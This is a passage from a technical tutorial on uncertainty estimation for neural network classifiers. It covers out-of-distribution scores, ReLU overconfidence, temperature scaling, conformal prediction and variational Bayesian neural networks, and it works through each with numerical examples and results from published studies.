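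(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score is a squared distance that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. The full method repeats the calculation at every layer, alters the pixels much as ODIN does, and combines the layers with learned weights. A later version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data. *SABRE* (2026) credits it with better results on unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar classes.

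### LogitGap and the search for a best score

Newer scores try to extract more from the same logits. LogitGap, which Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the average difference between the top logit and the others:

LogitGap = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ_j (z_max − z_j),

where the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes. For the cat photograph it is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The score rests on an observation about CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Familiar images had a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones, while the average logit was often similar. The least likely classes add mostly noise, so the recommended version uses only the top 20% or so of the logits.

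Liang and colleagues object that softmax ignores the absolute size of the logits. LogitGap also ignores their overall level, though, and stays at 2.5 when we subtract 3 from each. What it preserves is the size of the differences, which softmax compresses once the confidence is close to 1. Dividing the logits by a very high temperature T has nearly the same effect, because the maximum softmax probability is then approximately

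1/K + ((K − 1)/K²) × LogitGap / T,

which ranks inputs in the same order as LogitGap over all the classes. The paper proves that LogitGap lets through no more unfamiliar inputs than softmax at temperatures above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for ImageNet. Since the two scores nearly coincide at such temperatures, the theorem reveals little about softmax at ordinary ones, and the case for LogitGap depends on experiments.

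With CLIP and the ImageNet classes, LogitGap missed an average of 75.2% of the unfamiliar images across three difficult test sets, compared with 78.8% for softmax. The improvement is small, and a detector that misses three quarters of unfamiliar images is hardly usable.

The ranking of the scores also changes from test to test. In the next table, the first two rows of AUROC values come from Liu and colleagues, the next two from Liang and colleagues, and the last two from *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), which examines networks that learn their classes in stages.

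| Test | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 90.9 | – | 91.9 | – | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 75.5 | – | 79.6 | – | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 77.2 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 79.2 | – |
| Bird species, 5 stages | 79.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 | – | – |
| Bird species, 20 stages | 79.6 | 78.1 | 73.4 | – | – |

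Mahalanobis distance was the best of the listed scores on CIFAR-10 with one network and the worst with another. Energy did much better than softmax when the bird classifier learned its species in 5 stages, but much worse with 20. Entropy, which the table omits, did better than all three scores at 20 stages, with 80.6%. One possible reason is that classes learned at different times end up with logits at different levels, which would make the raw level a poor guide to uncertainty.

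The comparison between softmax and energy scores also depends on the measure. When Liang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, the two scores had almost the same AUROC, but the reported false positive rate was 37% for softmax and 48% for energy. Liu and colleagues had found a lower rate for energy. Part of this difference may come from how the false positive rate is defined, because Liang and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol, which swaps the positive and negative classes.

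Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of training by running 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They tested each combination on eight sets of unfamiliar images, and no detector was best throughout. The results only partly support many researchers' assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the original recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero.

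Some training recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of the maximum logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Several detectors that had performed well on models trained with the original recipe lost much of their advantage on models trained with the newer ones.

Distance-based scores currently do best on the hardest ImageNet test. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest false positive rate on six of them. On the largest network, it beat the next detector by only 2.8 points and still accepted 64% of the unfamiliar images. *SABRE* questions the assumption that a detector's benchmark results will carry over to deployment. All the logit scores take very little computation, so it makes sense to test several on the actual network,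 using the kinds of unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive, with the maximum softmax probability as the baseline.

### No option for "none of these"

Scores based on softmax probabilities can't show that none of the listed classes fits, as with the zip-code reader given a squashed bug. Suppose a bicycle yields logits of −3 for cat, −8 for dog and −9 for fox. All three are far lower than the logits for the cat photograph, yet the confidence in "cat" is 0.99. The maximum logit of −3 and the log-sum-exp of −2.99 would both indicate a problem.

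With models like CLIP, developers can partly fix this problem because they can add a class by writing down its name. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe NegLabel, a method that adds a large pool of words unlike any of the real classes. It scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the real names, so a bicycle can match "bicycle" instead of being forced into "cat". The method works only to the extent that the added words cover the images the model encounters. In their tests, which included NegLabel and a variant with words from a language model, every combination of model and detector let through at least 51% of the images in their new set.

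### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

The classifier gave the bicycle low logits, but unfamiliar inputs are not guaranteed to get low logits. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The family includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

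1. **The network is linear in pieces.** For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication and one addition, z = Vx + a. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.

2. **Scaling the input leads into a final region.** Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The points αx form a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

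3. **The gaps between logits grow without limit.** In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. This is a straight line in α with slope v_k · x. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Two classes could tie for the steepest slope, but only for a vanishingly small set of directions, provided that no two rows of V are identical.

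4. **Softmax turns growing gaps into certainty.** The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−gap_j)), where gap_j is the lead over class j. As the gaps grow, each exponential approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose the slopes are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0.5 for fox, with no constant terms. At α = 1 the confidence in "cat" is 0.63. At α = 2 the logits are 4, 2 and 1, as before, and the confidence is 0.84. It rises to 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10, even though the input has only moved further from the training data.

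A fixed temperature can't prevent this, because it divides the gaps between the logits by a constant and they still grow without limit. The margin approaches 1, the entropy approaches 0 and LogitGap grows without limit, so these scores fail too.

Whether energy and the maximum logit flag the input as unfamiliar depends on the sign of the largest slope. With the slopes above, the log-sum-exp reaches 20 at α = 10, and the input looks extremely familiar. With slopes of −1, −2 and −2.5, the confidences are the same but the log-sum-exp falls to −10, which would flag the input. The Mahalanobis distance is more reliable here. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's features, so the gaps between logits can keep growing only if the features keep moving away from the class averages, which increases the distance.

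Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which worked for every image. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and the scaled inputs exceed it. But when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

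The theorem explains less about ordinary unfamiliar photographs, which are not far from the training data in this sense. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 76% on those of CIFAR-100, which is too high but well short of certainty. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give equal probabilities on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This training lowered average confidence on plain noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but left it at 76% on CIFAR-100 images. The fix was incomplete even on noise, since scaling the input by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence.

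Softmax alone does not cause the high confidence of ReLU networks far from the data. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network returns nearly equal probabilities there, because its logits fade to zero as the input moves away from the stored training examples. The proof for ReLU networks also does not cover transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers usually rescale their features to a standard size before computing the logits, which bounds the logits, although the bound may still permit a confidence very close to 1. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the architecture could solve the problem for ReLU networks. Gillis and Trappenberg list a different remedy, from 2020, which keeps the trained network and treats only the weights of its last layer as uncertain.

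## Correcting a classifier's confidence with held-out data

The scores in the previous section only need to rank inputs correctly. Some decisions also require accurate probabilities, and a network's probabilities are often consistently too high or too low. When they are, a simple correction fitted on held-out data can remove most of the error. Conformal prediction instead uses held-out data to turn the probabilities into a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate. Both methods depend on the held-out data resembling the inputs the network will receive in use.

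### Why training leads to overconfidence

Suppose the cat photograph is in the training set and the network classifies it correctly. Doubling its logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, although the predicted class stays the same. Once a network classifies every training photograph correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1 always lowers the training loss. Training can do this just by enlarging the last layer's weights.

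If the original probabilities are right for new photographs like this one, doubling the logits raises the average loss on them from 0.52 to 0.73. It lowers the loss by 0.15 on each cat but raises it by 1.85 on each dog and 2.85 on each fox.

Guo and colleagues saw this happen in 2017 while training a 110-layer ResNet, a network whose connections can skip layers, on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images rose again while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more mistakes.

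Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. On CIFAR-100, adding layers or widening them tended to reduce errors but increased the expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim causality from these correlations. Overfitting may not fully explain poor calibration either. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points to theoretical work on simpler classifiers in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

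### Newer networks can be underconfident

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Many people had inferred such a trend from the 2017 results. The Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and the best calibrated families. Neither uses convolutions, which are layers that apply the same small filter across an image.

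Within a family, larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but neither size nor the amount of pretraining data could explain the differences between families. For one convolutional network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Training for longer made networks more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the explanation above. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause of the remaining differences.

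Some later networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for three image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for a less accurate Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt uses convolutions and the other two are transformers, so convolutions can't explain the underconfidence. Pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation are possible causes, but the study did not separate their effects.

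The pattern changed again when Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to four kinds of medical image. On these images, the convolutional networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Calibration also depends on the method of adaptation. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports that one way of tuning CLIP's text prompts makes the model overconfident on new classes, while another makes it underconfident on the classes used for tuning. We therefore have to measure whether confidence is too high or too low for each network and task.

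Better calibration is also not always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two related networks in a system that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One network had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is to fit a temperature T on held-out data. Guo and colleagues popularised it for neural networks, and the procedure has three steps:

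1. Run the trained network on held-out images and store the logits and the true labels. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Find the T that minimises the average NLL of softmax(z/T) on these images.
3. In use, divide the logits of each new image by that T before applying the softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. At T = 2, the logits of the cat photograph become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its probabilities change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

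Suppose 100 held-out photographs all have the original logits, and 63 show cats, 23 show dogs and 14 show foxes. The best temperature is almost exactly T = 2, where the average NLL is 0.90, compared with 1.05 at T = 1. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the average NLL equals the average entropy of the rescaled probabilities, which is the average NLL we would expect if those probabilities were right.

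Because the temperature is a single number, it can only correct an average. If the same 100 photographs showed 70 cats, 2 dogs and 28 foxes, the best temperature would not change, because the average logit of the true class would still be 3.12. The model would then give dogs a probability of 0.23, although only 2% of the photographs showed a dog.

Finding T is easy because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T (though not necessarily of T), so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Guo and colleagues found T in about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. The method also works without access to the logits, because the log probabilities give the same result.

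**A calibration set with no errors.** Mattei and Loureiro prove that the best temperature is unique if the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If it makes no mistakes, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, where every answer gets 100% confidence. A perfect score more likely means that the held-out set is too small than that the network never errs. A network with 98% accuracy has a 13% chance of classifying 100 random examples without a mistake. Requiring T to be at least 1 stops the correction from raising confidence, but would leave an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt uncorrected. Mild regularisation of the fit avoids that drawback.

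A linear scaler replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a scaler never changes which class comes first, whatever the logits, it is equivalent to temperature scaling.

When cat and dog tie for the highest logit, they must still tie after scaling. Otherwise, a tiny lead for one would become a lead for the other. The new cat–dog gap is a linear function of the logits that is zero at every such tie, so it must be a fixed multiple of the old gap. The same is true of the cat–fox and dog–fox gaps. Since the cat–fox gap is the sum of the other two, all three multiples must be equal. Scaling therefore multiplies every gap by the same positive number, 1/T. Because softmax depends only on the gaps, the resulting probabilities are the same as if every logit were divided by T.

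A more flexible method must therefore either be non-linear or risk changing some predictions. One non-linear option is to train a small network that sets a different temperature for each input. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why a single temperature works so well, because the ideal correction is generally non-linear even in very simple problems.

### Platt, vector and matrix scaling, and isotonic regression

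Temperature scaling derives from Platt scaling, a 1999 method for two classes, which turns a single logit z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))) and fits a and b on held-out data. Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling when b is fixed at zero and a = 1/T. Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by giving each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones.

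Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose four predictions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth are right. The outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the middle two are out of order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It can lower high confidences and raise low ones, which a single temperature can't do. It also fits noise easily when data are scarce, as the example shows. With more than two classes, the usual version corrects each class's probability separately and then rescales the results to sum to one. This can change the predicted class.

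The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They trained it with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, and fitted each correction on 5,000 held-out images.

| Correction | Numbers to fit for 100 classes | Can change the predicted class | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 12.67% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | 0.96% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | Yes | 0.90% |
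| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | Yes | 20.09% |
| Isotonic regression | Varies with the data | Yes | 4.16% |

Matrix scaling made the network's calibration worse because it had to fit twice as many parameters as there were images. The difference between temperature and vector scaling is far too small to matter on a test set of 10,000 images. Vector scaling's multipliers were also nearly equal, which made it almost the same as temperature scaling. Across all the image tests, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and network. This is impressive, but it falls short of the paper's claim that temperature scaling outperformed all other methods on vision tasks.

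Later work has narrowed the gap. Mattei and Loureiro report that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if carefully regularised. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 9.4% to 1.6%, but an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression did better for every network. On the medical images, temperature scaling and an extension of it were the most reliable. It therefore seems sensible to start with a single temperature and try a more flexible correction only when held-out data are plentiful.

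All these methods assume that each example has one correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this assumption works poorly when annotators disagree, and instead fits the correction to the distribution of their answers. If six of ten annotators label a blurred photograph "cat", the target for "cat" is 0.6.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Developers can also reduce overconfidence during training by changing the loss. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and divides the remainder equally among the other classes. With 10% smoothing and three classes, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 28, or about 3.33, and larger gaps raise it.

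Focal loss multiplies the NLL by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is often 2. For the cat photograph, this reduces the loss from 0.17 to 0.004, so an example the network already gets right has little further effect on training. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.84, the expected loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a reported probability of about 0.65. This may offset overconfidence, but it may also make the network underconfident.

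Label smoothing can overshoot in the same way. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), all the networks trained with it were underconfident on the held-out scans, with fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. Temperature scaling reduced test ECE in eight of nine runs, for instance from 6.2% to 3.1% for a large Vision Transformer, but test NLL and Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the held-out scans, close to the error-free case above, and the test scans were harder, so the fitted temperatures made the test predictions too confident.

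### Conformal prediction

A corrected confidence still comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one by returning a set of classes instead of a single answer. Its users choose a coverage, here meaning the share of inputs whose set contains the true class. (In the risk-coverage curve, by contrast, coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers.) Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 held-out photographs and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

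1. For each held-out photograph, compute a score of one minus the probability that the network gave the true class. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of photographs and α is the permitted error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so we take the 90th smallest.
3. For a new photograph, include every class whose score is no higher than this threshold.

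If the 90th smallest score is 0.90, every class with a probability of at least 0.10 enters the set. The cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, gets the set {cat, dog}. A clearer photograph with 0.95 for "cat" would get {cat} alone.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 held-out photographs and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same population satisfy this. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof that the new photograph's score for its true class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The set misses the true class only if that score ranks 91st to 100th, which has a probability of 10%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

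This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are miscalibrated. If the scores were random noise, the coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would be too large to be useful. However, the held-out photographs must not have influenced the network, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) justifies the method by assuming that the training data are independent of these photographs. The simplest way to combine the method with temperature scaling is to fit T on other images and then compute the scores from the rescaled probabilities.

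Small held-out sets limit the coverage we can ask for. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) requires that the position in step 2 not exceed n, the number of held-out examples. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 examples, and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, only a set containing all the classes would be guaranteed to reach the target.

### What the guarantee leaves out

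The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over both the new photographs and the possible held-out sets. A hospital has only one held-out set. With 99 examples, the true coverage of the resulting threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes roughly 1,000 examples.

Marginal coverage also doesn't guarantee that the set for a particular photograph contains the correct class. The bicycle from the previous section, which the network classified as a cat with 0.99 confidence, would get the set {cat}. A guarantee for every individual input would be much more useful, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to provide one is the trivial solution of including every class in the set.

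Coverage can also fall below the target for whole groups. If 80% of patients have harmless moles, and the sets cover 95% of those patients but only 70% of everyone else, average coverage is still 90%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets covered common moles more often than promised and the other six conditions, including melanoma, less often, although the overall guarantee held.

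Mehrtens and colleagues used adaptive prediction sets, which add classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this variant because sets built with the simpler score include the true class too rarely for difficult groups. The melanoma result shows that the variant does not reliably fix this problem for individual classes. Calibrating each class separately would fix it, but this requires enough labelled examples of every rare disease.

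Another mistake is to treat a set with only one class as 90% certain. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a two-class test where 90% of the sets contain both classes and 10% contain only the wrong one. Coverage is exactly 90%, but every single-class set is wrong. Real networks do much better, but only because their confidence already ranks answers well. In two-class tasks, such as telling benign from malignant, a set that contains both classes is also of little help to a doctor.

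### When the data change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both apply values fitted on held-out data to new data, so both can fail under distribution shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states that a temperature tuned on the original data often fails to transfer. When Hekler and colleagues tuned a temperature for EVA on clean ImageNet images, the ECE was higher than with no correction, by 1.8 points on images corrupted at the second-highest severity and by 3.4 points at the highest.

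EVA was underconfident before temperature scaling. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which pushes a model toward overconfidence, so the two errors partly cancelled until scaling removed the underconfidence. For the older ResNet and Vision Transformer, temperature scaling still helped on two sets of naturally shifted photographs, though it helped less on the harder set.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only when the new inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrated CIFAR-10 classifiers for 80% coverage and tested them on two newer collections of photographs from the same ten classes. Coverage fell to 66% on one and 64% on the other. Recalibrating on labelled images from the new collections restored coverage to about 80% but made the prediction sets larger.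 The paper's own adjustment for shift reached 92% and 88% coverage, but its prediction sets held more than two classes on average.

Other methods widen the prediction sets in advance to allow for a chosen amount of shift in the data. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), these methods kept coverage higher than the standard method did on corrupted ImageNet images, but a strong enough corruption exceeded any fixed allowance. A larger allowance makes the sets larger even when the data have not shifted.

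A change in class proportions can also break the guarantee, even if the images of each class look the same as before. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this on tissue images by altering the proportions. If a hospital knows the new proportions from patient records, it can reweight its held-out data to match. Changes in the images themselves are harder to correct. Coverage also failed on images from clinics that had not contributed training data, and restoring it took 1,000 labelled images from those clinics. Mehrtens and colleagues add that so many new labels may be better used to improve the classifier.

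## Training a Bayesian neural network by variational inference

A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over its weights, whereas temperature scaling and conformal prediction adjust the outputs of a single trained network. Variational inference is a way to train a Bayesian neural network from scratch, with much the same gradient descent as ordinary training.

### The posterior for a single weight

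Suppose we model y as a multiple of an input x, so that y = wx plus random noise with a variance of 1. The *prior* is the distribution we give w before seeing any data, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). We then observe y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 2. The *likelihood* is the probability density of these observations for a given value of w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of w once we have seen the data D:

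p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

If we take minus the logarithm and collect the terms that contain w, we get

½w² + ½(2 − w)² + ½(3 − 2w)² = 3(w − 4/3)² + constant.

This has the form of a Gaussian with mean 4/3 (about 1.33) and variance 1/6. Without the prior, the best-fitting value would be 1.6, so the prior has moved the estimate towards zero.

To predict y at a new x, we average the model's predictions over the posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive*:

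p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

In this example it is a Gaussian with mean 1.33x and variance 1 + x²/6.

| x | Mean prediction | Variance from noise | Variance from not knowing w | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 13.33 | 1 | 16.67 | 17.67 |

The prediction becomes less certain as x moves away from the data, whereas an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction.

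Computing the posterior assumes that the model family is correct. If the true relation were a curve, more data would still shrink the variance of w towards zero, and we would become certain of the wrong line. He et al. count the choice of model family and a mismatch between the training data and the data the model is used on as separate sources of model uncertainty, and treat Bayesian neural networks as a way to represent uncertainty about the parameters.

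### Why networks need an approximation

The denominator p(D), which averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights, is hard to compute for a neural network. We could ignore it above because we recognised the posterior as Gaussian. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so its posterior has no such standard form. Computing the average by brute force is infeasible, because trying ten values for each weight in a small digit classifier with 500,000 weights would take 10^500,000 evaluations.

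The posterior also has many modes. If we swap two hidden units together with their weights, the network's outputs stay the same. A solution with 50 distinct units in one layer therefore has about 3 × 10^64 equivalent copies in different parts of weight space.

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained solution. Neal sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but very slow. Hinton and Van Camp proposed a variational approximation in 1993, and Graves developed a practical version in 2011. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) built on both with Bayes by Backprop, which trains a distribution over weights with ordinary backpropagation.

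### The variational objective

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual choice, called the mean-field approximation, treats the weights as independent and gives each one a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. This doubles the number of parameters to train.

To define "closest", we use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the approximation q and a target distribution p:

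KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)],

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. We can't compute it directly for the posterior, but Bayes' rule lets us rewrite it:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

= E_q[−ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + ln p(D).

The term ln p(D) does not depend on q, so we can drop it. The loss is then the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training data plus the KL divergence of q from the prior. Many papers equivalently maximise the negative of this loss, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

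For one weight and the prior N(0, 1), the KL term is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The loss for our two data points is then, apart from constants,

½[(2 − m)² + (3 − 2m)² + 5s²] + ½[m² + s² − ln s²].

The loss is lowest at m = 4/3 and s² = 1/6, which is exactly the posterior we found before. The expected NLL alone would be lowest at m = 1.6 and s = 0, which is an ordinary trained model. The KL term keeps s from reaching zero because it contains −ln s², which grows without limit as s approaches zero.

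The match is exact only because the true posterior is a Gaussian over a single weight. With several weights, the independence assumption makes q too narrow. If the true posterior gives two weights a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field Gaussian gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The KL divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises it for missing a mode, so a single Gaussian usually fits only one mode.

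### One step of Bayes by Backprop

The expected NLL is an average over infinitely many weight settings, so Bayes by Backprop estimates it from random samples. Suppose training on the one-weight model currently has m = 1 and s = 0.5. A step then works as follows:

1. Draw ε from N(0, 1). Say we get −1.
2. Form the weight w = m + sε = 0.5.
3. Run the model with this weight. It predicts 0.5 and 1 where the data are 2 and 3. The loss, ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), is 5.28.
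4. Compute the gradients of this loss with respect to m and s, which are −5 and 3.
5. Move both against their gradients. At a learning rate of 0.01, m rises to 1.05 and s falls to 0.47.

Writing the weight as m + sε makes step 4 possible because it separates the randomness from the parameters we want to train. In a network, every weight has its own m, s and ε. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the NLL with respect to each sampled weight, and the algorithm rescales that derivative to update both m and s. To keep the standard deviation positive, Blundell and colleagues train a parameter ρ and set s = ln(1 + exp(ρ)).

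The gradients are noisy. If we had drawn ε = 1 instead, the gradients would have been 1 and −1, and the step would have moved both parameters away from their best values. The gradients from the two draws average to −2 and 1, which is the exact gradient in this example. Over many small steps, m settles near 1.33 and s near 0.41.

Training usually processes the data in small batches, so we have to divide the KL term among them. With M batches, each normally gets 1/M of it. If we add the full KL term to every batch, the prior counts M times and the model underfits. Blundell and colleagues preferred an uneven division in which the first batch of each pass gets about half of the KL term, the next a quarter, and so on.

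### Predicting with sampled networks

To classify a photograph with a trained Bayesian classifier, we again sample weights. We draw several complete sets, run each resulting network, and average the softmax probabilities.

We have to average the probabilities, not the logits. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and cat's logit is 5 above dog's in one sampled network and 1 below it in another. The networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the logits first would put cat's logit 2 above dog's, giving a probability of 0.88 and hiding most of the disagreement between the networks.

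Blundell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. The error rate was 1.32%, compared with 1.36% for dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and 1.88% for ordinary training. These figures measure accuracy, not uncertainty. The evidence on uncertainty came from two other experiments. In the first, which fitted networks to a noisy curve, the prediction intervals widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network remained confident. In the second, a game about eating mushrooms, some of them poisonous, an agent learned faster when it chose actions with sampled weights than when it chose a fixed share of its actions at random.

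### Choices that affect the result

If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, the effect on the spread of the outputs multiplies from layer to layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate that with four hidden layers of 50 units each, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training, whereas targets are usually scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The usual remedy is to divide the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer.

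The shape of the prior also matters. The 1.32% error rate came from a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, which lets most weights stay near zero and a few grow large. With a single Gaussian prior, the same network had a 2.04% error rate, worse than ordinary training. Blundell and colleagues also tried to learn the prior's parameters during training, but this made the results worse because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights.

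If the **initial variance** of the weights is too high, training may never begin to fit the data. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with their variational optimiser, IVON. The table shows part of their results. The standard deviations are approximate and assume 50,000 training images.

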